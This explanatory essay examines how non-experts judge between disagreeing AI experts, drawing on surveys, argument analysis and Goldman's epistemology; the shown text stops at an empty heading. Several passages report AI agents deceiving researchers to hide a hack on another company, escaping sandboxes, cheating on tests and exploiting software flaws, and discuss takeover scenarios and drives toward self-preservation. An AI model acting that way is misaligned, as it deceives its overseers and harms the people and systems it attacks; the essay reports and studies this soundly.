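# How policymakers and the public judge between conflicting expert claims about AI capabilities

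## What the dispute is about and who has to judge it

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree about how fast AI is advancing, how far present methods can take it and how dangerous it is. Policymakers (elected or appointed officials and the senior staff who help them shape public decisions) and voters have to act on these questions anyway. Few of them can check the technical claims, so they must decide which experts to believe. Scholars have studied this problem mostly on subjects such as climate change and vaccines, where nearly all specialists agree and non-experts only have to find out what the consensus is. Surveys of AI specialists, by contrast, show wide disagreement.

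Credentials do not settle the dispute, because experts with the same impressive credentials disagree. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI, in which large neural networks are trained on data. After addressing a closed briefing for US senators on September 16, 2026, Hinton told reporters that Congress might have only one year left to impose safety measures (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). Two weeks later, LeCun said in an interview that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

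Both men were talking about the same event. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Hinton stressed that the agents had worked out how to collaborate and had deceived the researchers to hide what they did. LeCun replied that the agents had done "exactly what they've been asked to do", and blamed OpenAI's engineers for building leaky "sandboxes", the sealed environments meant to contain such tests. Their accounts barely conflict on the facts, but the two men disagree about whether the hack was an engineering lapse or an early sign of what more capable systems will do.

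Officials split in much the same way. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called the hack the "responsibility of OpenAI management", according to Forlini. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), the sponsors of three state AI laws described reports of agents cheating on tests and hacking companies as a "warning shot".

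### Scaling and artificial general intelligence

Much of the argument about capability is about scaling, which means improving AI systems by training and running them with more computing power and data. The classic evidence for it is a 2020 paper by OpenAI researchers, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained language models of many sizes and measured how badly each one predicted the next piece of a text. The error fell along a power law, in proportion to C^(−α), where C is the computing power used in training and α is a small positive number. If ten times the computing power cuts the error by a tenth, another tenfold increase cuts the remaining error by a tenth. Some of the trends held over a more than ten-million-fold range.

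A scaling optimist expects scaling and related methods to keep producing large gains in capability. A skeptic doubts that current methods will reach human-level ability soon, or at all. Neither term describes a person's view of AI's risks.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, is the best-known skeptic. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) restated two objections to the scaling argument. The first is that predicting words is different from understanding them, so a model's error can keep falling while the ability that matters doesn't improve. The second is that a scaling law is only an observed regularity, and nothing guarantees that it will continue. Marcus compares it to Moore's Law, the decades-long trend in computer chips that arguably began to slow. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, made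 the same comparison in late 2024.

Marcus concluded in February 2025 that "pure scaling", by which he meant adding data and computing power to training, had failed. By then companies had also begun to give models more computing time to work through a problem before answering, which Marcus called "a new thing to try to scale". Under the broader definition, this also counts as scaling. One expert can therefore say that scaling has failed and another that it is working, even though they hardly disagree about the evidence.

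The term artificial general intelligence (AGI) causes similar trouble. It usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work, but the definition varies from speaker to speaker. Lichtenberg (2025), in *‘It’s almost tragic’*, defines it as a hypothetical AI with humanlike reasoning abilities. Bengio wrote in late 2025 that AI could "surpass most individuals across most cognitive tasks" within a few years. The Daily Beast quoted this remark alongside an estimate from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that AI would match human cognitive abilities in five to ten years. Elon Musk had predicted AI "smarter than any one human" by about the end of 2025. A reader who treats these dates as predictions of the same thing will overestimate some of the speakers' disagreements and underestimate others.

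### Two questions, four positions

News stories tend to merge the question of AI's capabilities (what it will be able to do, and when) with the question of its danger (how much harm it will cause, and whether people can keep control of it). The technology journalist Casey Newton did this in a widely read essay on AI skepticism, which contrasted the view that AI is "fake and sucks" with mounting evidence that it is "real and dangerous". Gary Marcus objected in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism* that this is a false choice. A system that can't tell fact from falsehood can still produce propaganda, and an army can still use an error-prone system to pick targets.

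Taking the questions separately gives four positions.

| | Sees serious danger and wants strong safeguards | Thinks the danger overstated or opposes a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| **Doubts current methods** | Gary Marcus | Yann LeCun |
| **Expects fast progress** | Geoffrey Hinton, Dario Amodei | Mark Zuckerberg |

Marcus expects AGI to arrive eventually, but only after new ideas. He wants regulation now because he might be wrong. He argues that even a 5% chance of that is reason to prepare, and that a global treaty could take a decade to negotiate. He repeated this message widely in the news in the autumn of 2026. He told PBS News that companies could not police themselves, in *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026). A week later he predicted loss of life on Fox Business, as Moriarty (2026) reported in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead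 to deaths*. He also wants the law to hold companies liable for damage, but he criticizes people who offer liability as a replacement for regulation in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026).

In *Sam Altman says trust me*, Marcus (2026) dismissed the AI side of comparisons with nuclear war as "mere speculation" and doubted that AI would ever attack people on its own. He worries instead about people using AI for scams and attacks on poorly protected infrastructure. A viewer could easily have grouped him with Hinton, so the claim that "AI is dangerous" also needs to specify which harms it means.

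LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, doubts that the current kind of language model will lead to human-level intelligence. His company, AMI Labs, builds "world models", systems meant to learn how their surroundings behave. He considers warnings of extinction destructive, and told Forlini that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push". He does, however, think many laboratories lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity.

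Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects rapid progress and fears it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he points out that four years earlier AI models could hardly write a sensible line of code, and that they now write most of the software at the leading AI developers. In January 2026 he had warned of a "real danger" of civilization-level damage, in an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) previewed. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, has opened a laboratory devoted to superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, but he objected when rival executives proposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers depend on, gave the blunter advice to "run as fast as you can," according to a Guardian report excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic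 Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

### The public dispute since 2022

Marcus published "Deep learning is hitting a wall" in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The field's leaders mocked him, including LeCun and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote, "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic". LeCun has since come to doubt language models, but he only partly agrees with Marcus, since he still builds on deep learning.

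In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it, as did Hinton and Bengio. The NZ Herald remarked that industry leaders were in the unusual position of racing to build a technology while arguing that it posed grave risks and needed tighter regulation.

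Two documents published in April 2025 set out the opposing forecasts most fully. *AI 2027*, by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and reaches superhuman ability within about three years. In one of its two endings, the AI kills humanity. The Knight First Amendment Institute published the other document, *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

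Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" in their title does not mean unimportant. They offer the phrase as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. The prediction rests on separating the stages by which a technology takes effect. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and then people and organizations adopt those products and rearrange their work around them. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen, so a sudden improvement in AI capabilities need not cause equally sudden economic change. Narayanan and Kapoor expect transformative effects to take decades. They also expect people to stay in control, with a growing share of human jobs consisting of supervising AI, and they consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent.

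Narayanan and Kapoor therefore advise governments to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks. They argue that drastic measures to restrain a superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turns out to be normal, because the likely harms would then be familiar ones such as inequality. The main disagreement between the two documents is over whether AI can speed up AI research. Slow adoption of AI by hospitals or law firms would do little to hold back a laboratory that uses its own models to build better ones. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such "fast takeoff" scenarios, but they present their essay as stating a worldview and do not answer the opposing arguments point by point.

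For a while events seemed to support the skeptics. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 to widespread disappointment, and Altman conceded that the company had "totally screwed up" the launch. Marcus told Lichtenberg that the model was "underwhelming" and had been "sold, basically, as AGI". That month Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who is influential in Washington, co-wrote an article saying it was uncertain when AGI would arrive. The political scientist Henry Farrell read the article as a retreat from Schmidt's earlier position.

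The short lull ended on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case a slowdown becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signatories said competition kept any one laboratory from slowing down alone.

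On September 12, Amodei published an essay arguing that developers must pace their work. He thought AI agents might take over the entire internet in as little as six months. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed his position within nine hours. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, the appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that would protect the companies from competitors.

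### Why outsiders cannot simply check

Some of the best evidence is private. The public learned what Mythos could do because Anthropic chose to disclose it, and Anthropic decided when and in what form. Amodei's September plan would give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to the laboratories, with desks, badges and company laptops. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to this. It would help, but policymakers would still have to rely on the evaluators' word.

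Published test results also need interpreting. In 2020 Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis listed questions that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, failed. Later models answered them correctly. Marcus replied that the questions had presumably entered the training data, and that the general weaknesses in physical, psychological and mathematical reasoning remained. That verdict is now out of date for mathematics, at least. But the worry is fair, because a correct answer can come from a general ability or from exposure to that very question, and a score alone does not show which. A high score also does not show how soon a hospital or a ministry will be able to use the model, which Narayanan and Kapoor argue determines its effect on society.

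Many of the claims also concern the future. Hinton gave Congress perhaps one year. In November, Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'* a three-year warning from the Hinton Lectures in Toronto about AI outsmarting human control. No experiment available today can confirm or refute either. Waiting may not help much, because if governments act and no disaster follows, one camp will credit the precautions and the other will say the threat was never real.

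Non-experts therefore rely on credibility cues, such as credentials, interests or past accuracy, which let them judge an expert without judging the subject. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* recommends Marcus to its readers as "highly respected". Huang attacked Hinton's past predictions, and Hinton answered him (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). Experts on every side have financial interests. Amodei sells the technology he warns about, and Huang sells the chips it uses. LeCun warned of a "big bubble explosion" at the AI laboratories while raising $1 billion for his own venture (Constantin, 2026, *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*).

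Most people get both the claims and the cues for judging them from the news media, where journalists often follow the balance norm of giving both sides of a dispute a voice. On September 15, 2026, the BBC played clips of Altman, Huang and Senator Bernie Sanders back to back, two meant to reassure viewers and one to alarm them, and then let Marcus rebut them. Marcus found none of the three credible but did not fault the BBC, since all the clips were newsworthy.

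Experts' past forecasts would be a better guide if others could score them. A forecaster is well calibrated when events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the things they call 70% likely occur. Most public statements about AI cannot be scored this way. Hinton said "maybe" without giving a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they take to be the median outcome but say that they have not tried to quantify probabilities. Musk named a date, which has passed, but a judge would still have to decide what "smarter than any one human" meant.

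## How far AI experts disagree, and over what

Experts rarely attach probabilities to their public claims, but several research groups have surveyed them for numerical estimates. Other groups have analyzed the experts' arguments to find exactly where they diverge. How much an outsider can check depends on what the experts disagree about.

### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI since 2016. It asks researchers who have published in leading AI conferences and journals when AI will reach human-level ability and how good or bad the consequences will be. In 2023 it widened the pool from two publication venues to six, and 2,778 people answered, up from 738 a year earlier. About 15% of the people contacted took part.

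*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the survey's 2023 edition, reports very different forecasts for two milestones that sound alike. The first was "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were to consider whether such machines were feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt them, according to the instruction that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI Impacts Survey*. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance of such machines by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The second milestone was every occupation becoming fully automatable, for which the 50% date was 2116.

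Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every job. The date for full automation should therefore be no later than the date for high-level machine intelligence, yet it came out 69 years later. The 50% date for high-level machine intelligence barely changed between the 2016 survey (2061) and the 2022 survey (2060), then moved 13 years closer in the fourteen months that included the release of ChatGPT. The date for full automation moved 48 years closer in the same period. Researchers who revise their estimates by decades in little over a year did not hold the earlier ones very firmly.

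The combined forecast is an average of many individual ones, and AI Impacts stressed in its summary that individuals disagreed a lot. Many respondents were also uncertain themselves, so a news story that sorts experts into optimists and pessimists misdescribes a large share of them. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among those who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

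Wording also affected the answers on extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the survey has worded the question in four ways, and that the median answer was 5% on most versions and 10% on one. The version that drew 10% asked about people failing to control advanced AI, causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. A broader version, about AI advances causing such an outcome by any route, drew 5%, even though the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that contains it. Presumably the mention of losing control brought a particular story to mind and made the outcome seem more probable. Depending on the version, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

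AI Impacts published the 2024 edition in September 2026. Its results page, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, describes advanced AI in the rest of its title as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, reports that over half of the respondents gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or similar disempowerment, and that 72% wanted more priority for safety research. The first result may be nearly the same as in 2023, when the highest figure was already 51%. Alexander reasonably uses the survey as evidence against the theory that AI companies invented the fear of extinction to promote their products, since most of the respondents are academics with no company affiliation.

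The 2024 answers were close to two years old when they were published. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared a range of forecasts with the following 18 months and found that AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred. Dates from the older surveys are therefore better evidence of what researchers believed at the time than of what they believe now.

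Nobody knows how the people who ignored the survey invitation would have answered. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential, which would make the forecast dates too early. People who worry about AI may also be more willing to answer. These two effects would bias the results on danger in opposite directions, and nobody has measured them well enough to correct for them.

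### Whether scaling will lead to AGI

The survey that skeptics quote most often comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. AAAI (2025) opened a questionnaire to its whole community as part of a report on the future of AI research, and 475 people answered. About two-thirds gave a university as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research and about a fifth were students. Just over half were in North America.

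On the scaling question, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* presented this as a verdict on how companies should spend their money, which the question did not cover. A researcher who expects AGI in ten years through scaling plus one new idea would also have answered "unlikely", as would Marcus, who expects AGI eventually. The result is therefore compatible with the 2047 date in the Expert Survey, because the scaling question was about the method for reaching AGI, not the date.

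It is also unclear which approaches respondents counted as current. AAAI's panel worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, when giving models extra computing time to reason was still new, and some respondents may have seen it as a departure from current methods.

Another part of the survey helps explain the doubt. AAAI asked what share of symbolic techniques, the older methods that work by explicit rules and logic, AI would need to reach human-level reasoning. Almost 62% of those who answered said at least half. Respondents could skip topics, and only about 55% took the questions on reasoning, so this figure is based on roughly 260 people. They may well have been the ones who work on reasoning.

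These researchers doubted the method but still took its risks seriously. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 77% put designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, a member of the AAAI panel, told New Scientist that the vast investments in scaling had always seemed "misplaced" because there was no comparable effort to understand the systems. Russell is also one of the best-known academics warning about the loss of control over AI.

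### Where the arguments part

Surveys record what experts conclude, while *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines how experts reach their conclusions. It uses the Lex Fridman Podcast because the interviews, which often run two or three hours, give guests time to explain their reasoning, and because the host asks many of them about the same themes. The material covers 491 episodes from April 2018 to March 2026.

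There were too many arguments to compare by hand, so Koçak and colleagues used three language models. Two models did each step independently, and a third checked both results against the source and produced the final version. The models first summarized what each guest said about AI's risks and effects. From each summary, they extracted the guest's conclusions and the chain of premises behind each one, including unstated premises that the argument needed. They found 1,943 relevant conclusions, about three-quarters of which relied on at least one unstated premise. Two doctoral students then reviewed 200 of the chains and accepted 196 without reservation. This review did not cover the later step, in which the models decided what kind of disagreement each pair of arguments contained.

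Of the 1,943 conclusions, 209 concerned existential risk, the danger that AI will wipe out humanity or do it irreparable damage. Koçak and colleagues classed 106 as pessimistic, 87 as optimistic and 16 as neutral. "Optimistic" refers only to the consequences of AI, so LeCun counts as an optimist although he is skeptical of current methods.

The models then paired every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, and classified 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs as real contradictions. They searched each pair for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled all the others. If disagreement were spread evenly over an argument, each type of premise would make up the same share of root disagreements as of all premises.

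| Type of premise | What it asserts | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | One thing brings about or prevents another | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | Something will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | Something is or has been the case | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | Something is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional | A term covers certain things | about 5% | about 4% |

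Causal claims and forecasts account for about two-thirds of the roots of disagreement. Facts make up the largest share of the premises but almost a fifth of the roots, about half of what they would make up if the roots were spread evenly across the premises. Koçak and colleagues conclude that the two sides "rarely divide over current facts", which is a little stronger than their numbers support, since almost a fifth is more than "rarely" suggests.

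The pessimists' most common argument, made by 12 speakers, was that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would pursue them without leaving a place for humans. Ten optimists argued that there is no credible path to superintelligence any time soon. That is a claim about capabilities, so the dispute over existential risk is partly a dispute over scaling. Other optimists argued that AI lacks the drives that would make it dangerous, because it is designed by people rather than evolved.

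### LeCun and Yampolskiy

In one of their detailed comparisons, Koçak and colleagues contrast LeCun's views with those of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who believes that nobody can control a superintelligence permanently. The comparison draws on separate interviews the two men gave to Fridman, not a debate between them.

LeCun concluded that people can manage the catastrophic risks through gradual development and countermeasures. He predicted that each person will have an AI assistant at least as smart as an AI built to manipulate them, and that the assistant will block the attack much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also argued that defenses have historically followed each technological breakthrough, and that advances spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

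Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He said it would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a hundred years or more. Nobody has built anything like that, a premise he left unstated and the models supplied. He added that AI systems will keep improving and eventually modify themselves, and that an existential disaster leaves no chance to fix a mistake.

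Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about the current state of the technology. Their disagreement comes down to three roots.

- Will capabilities grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up? This is a forecast, and four lesser disagreements between the two men depend on it.
- Could many well-behaved AI systems contain the damage from a bad one, so that society recovers? This is a causal question.
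- Does the record of past countermeasures apply to a disaster from which nobody recovers? The models classed this as factual.

Testing the best available chatbot would not settle any of these disagreements, though an outsider could follow the first over time by watching how fast new models improve. A fact-checker can't always settle a "factual" disagreement. In the third, for example, a historian could confirm that virus scanners followed computer viruses, but that would not establish whether the pattern would hold for a superintelligence.

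Fridman chooses his podcast guests, so they are not a representative sample of AI researchers. People may also give reasons in an interview that differ from those that persuaded them, as Koçak and colleagues acknowledge. Disagreement about values could be especially hard to detect, because speakers left 42.5% of their value judgments unstated and the models had to infer them. The method still finds such disagreement in other debates. On AI companions, the researcher Andrew Huberman disputed whether comfort from an artificial partner was the kind of good that should count, but not the figures that the entrepreneur Eugenia Kuyda gave for reduced loneliness. On jobs, nearly half of the root disagreements were over forecasts.

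### Two pictures of AI

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Severin Field, 2025) also starts with Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. To find out what explains such a gap, Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and received 111 responses (about 10%). The survey defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

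Opinions fell into two clusters, and a person's answer to one question predicted their other answers fairly well. The first group saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off an AI that misbehaves, and that warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated. The second group saw advanced AI as an agent that may escape control, and expected it to develop drives toward self-preservation and power.

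Many respondents fit neither cluster exactly. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. The two are consistent, since a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention, but a journalist could base opposite headlines on them. On scaling, the sample resembled AAAI's, with only 27% agreeing that existing machine learning methods can produce AGI. The safety researchers, of whom there were at most about ten, thought this more likely than the other academics did.

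Field also asked how well respondents knew certain ideas. Instrumental convergence, a basic idea in AI safety, is the theory that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Among respondents, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Respondents who knew scalable oversight well were less likely to think people can always turn an AI off (15%, against 41% of the rest).

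Field suggests that much of the doubt about AI risk comes from not knowing AI safety research, but the evidence for this is thin. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of only 0.23 with rejecting the view that risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Worry about AI could also lead people to read the safety literature, rather than the other way around. Field recruited most of the safety researchers through a safety fellowship, where they would have encountered both the research and other people's concern about AI risk.

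An experiment within the survey also counts against the explanation. Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short passages, including a warning by Russell, a dramatic scenario of rapid progress by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a news article that did not mention AGI. None of the passages changed opinions much. The experiment gives no sign that skeptics change their minds once they hear the arguments, though a few minutes of reading is a weak test of what years of study might do.

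Both sides had gaps in their knowledge, with the most worried respondents knowing slightly less about practical machine learning. Each side can therefore accuse the other of lacking the relevant expertise, and an outsider has to decide which kind of expertise is relevant before credentials can help.

### When opponents work together

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, spent months running an adversarial collaboration between a small group of people who were concerned about AI and another group who doubted the danger. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to identify the source of their disagreement and the evidence that would change their minds. Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues published the results in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

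At the start, the median member of the concerned group gave a 25% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median member of the doubting group gave 0.1%. After months of discussion, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. The concerned group's estimate was still more than 160 times as high, so lack of contact with the other side's arguments is unlikely to explain the gap.

Koçak and colleagues point out that the collaboration and their own analysis both traced the disagreement to different causal models and forecasts, and found little moral conflict. This agreement is useful because the two studies have different weaknesses. Participants in the collaboration could ask one another about unstated values, which nobody can do with a transcript. Their failure to converge may also be less discouraging for policymakers than it looks, because the participants started with firm views,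 and someone who has not yet taken a side might learn more from the same exchange.

### What an outsider can check

Checking the facts about today's AI is still worthwhile, because some claims about it are wrong, but it won't settle most of this dispute. Research can narrow a causal disagreement, for instance by testing whether one AI system reliably catches another's misbehavior, although experiments on present systems may not predict the behavior of much more capable ones. Forecasts can be checked with time, sometimes sooner than expected. In 2025, experts on the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of them put it at 81% and another quarter at 30%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. OpenAI's agents solved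 one in September 2026, as Live Science reported that month.

New evidence changes some experts' minds but not others'. In November 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, had previously given a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace a company's entire human research staff before 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, now says this will probably happen in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected other revisions prompted by the same estimate and found that many skeptics remained. A doubling of speed matters much more to someone who believes that AI will keep accelerating its own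 development than to someone who expects other bottlenecks to limit progress.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed several tests for non-experts, one of which is to count the experts on each side. This test is also hard to apply to AI, because the count depends on whether safety researchers, academics or company engineers are asked, and on the exact question. An official could cite the same survey to tell a legislature that AI researchers expect machines to match human workers by 2047 or by 2116, depending on which question the official quoted.

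## Theories of how a non-expert can judge between experts

An official who cannot check a forecast about AI can still learn about the person who made it. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) asks how much this can help a non-expert. In what Alvin Goldman called the novice/two-expert problem, a novice must decide which of two self-proclaimed experts to believe when they contradict each other, without first becoming an expert. Goldman compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses. The juror did not see the crime, but can ask whether each witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is.

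The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind, because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman replies that a novice can have reasons of another kind, which are reasons to think that one expert has better grounds than the other. He looks for them in five places:

- the arguments the two experts give for their own views and against each other's
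- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by people able to judge expertise, including formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

In *Expertise and public policy*, an Australian Parliamentary Library paper, Thomas and Buckmaster (2013) turn much the same list into advice for policymakers. They suggest asking whether the arguments make sense, which expert seems more credible, which side more experts support, whether anyone has a relevant interest or bias, and what the experts' track records are. Answering these questions takes what they call "social expertise", the everyday ability to judge whom to believe when one can't judge what to believe. They also want policymakers to work out which fields a question belongs to before choosing among experts, a step that is already contentious for AI.

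### Judging the argument without judging the subject

Much of what experts say is esoteric, Goldman's term for claims that a novice has no way to verify. But a novice can still observe how the experts argue. If one expert answers every piece of evidence the other offers, and the other never answers back, the novice can reasonably infer that the first expert knows more, even without being able to tell whether the answers are correct. Goldman calls this advantage in debate dialectical superiority. He puts much less weight on quick and smooth delivery, because a witness can be coached to speak that way.

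In the autumn of 2026 Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker, who doubts the more extreme warnings about AI, to a public debate. Pinker answered in writing. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, objected that live debates are confrontational and do not seek the truth, and listed reasons to think AI less dangerous than Alexander believes. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, agreed about live debates and took up the arguments, and Pinker returned in November with a long essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*

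Goldman's test works better on a written exchange than on a live debate, because delivery matters less and a reader can check which points were answered. But practiced writers with weeks to reply seldom leave a point unanswered, so the test is unlikely to pick a winner between them. The exchange between Alexander and Pinker was also partly about conduct. Alexander wrote that he had proposed the debate because he found Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable", not to find the truth.

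The test is more useful when someone makes a claim without an argument. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that the AI companies were gambling with everyone's lives. When CNN asked him how AI could cause extinction, he pointed to the OpenAI hack, which had already been in the news. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade above 10%. The science writer Philip Ball (2026) complains in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that Coxon's answer contained no inside knowledge and that nobody seemed curious how Hubinger had reached his number. A novice can't check Hubinger's figure, or LeCun's figure of effectively zero, but can notice that neither comes with an explanation of how it was reached.

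### Counting the experts

Goldman uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence, to show when a non-expert is right to side with the majority of experts.

Suppose a yes-or-no claim, such as that AI will reach some level of ability by 2030, starts at even odds, and each expert is right 70% of the time. An expert will endorse the claim with probability 0.7 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false, so one endorsement multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and one rejection multiplies them by 3/7. If ten experts reach their views independently, and nine endorse the claim while one rejects it, the odds that it is true become (7/3)⁹ × 3/7 = (7/3)⁸, or about 879 to 1.

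Now suppose that the nine are all repeating one source. Once the novice has heard the first expert, X, the endorsement of a second, Y, multiplies the odds by

P(Y endorses, given that X does and the claim is true) / P(Y endorses, given that X does and the claim is false).

If Y copies everything X says, Y will agree with X whether X is right or wrong, so both probabilities are 1 and their ratio is 1. If Y copies X only 40% of the time, but equally often whether X is right or wrong, the ratio is 0.4/0.4, which is also 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Nine experts of this kind count as one, so a single expert on the other side leaves the odds at 1 to 1.

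| How ten experts divide | Odds that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| Nine against one, all independent, each right 70% of the time | 879 to 1 |
| Nine repeating one source, against one independent expert | 1 to 1 |
| Six against four, all independent, each right 70% of the time | 5.4 to 1 |
| Seven who are right 70% of the time against three who are right 90% of the time, all independent | about 1 to 2 |

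The last row illustrates Goldman's warning that a smaller group can carry more weight if its members are more reliable.

AI researchers are not independent in the required sense. They read the same papers and see the same results, so they tend to make the same mistakes. The AAAI survey found a split of about three to one on whether scaling will yield AGI. If 400 independent experts, each right 70% of the time, split 300 to 100, the odds that the majority was right would be above 10⁷³ to 1. No survey of researchers could justify such certainty about the future of a technology. The 70% figure is also an assumption. If experts do no better than chance on a question, their endorsements don't change the odds, however many there are.

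Experts can listen to one another and still be independent. Goldman also counts someone as independent if they hear a colleague's reasons, think of objections the colleague had missed, and agree only after answering them. The three Turing Award winners shared a field for decades and still disagree, which suggests that they are not copying each other. Counting Hinton and Bengio against LeCun gives (7/3)² × 3/7 = 7/3, the same result a novice would get from hearing one expert.

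### What a credential certifies

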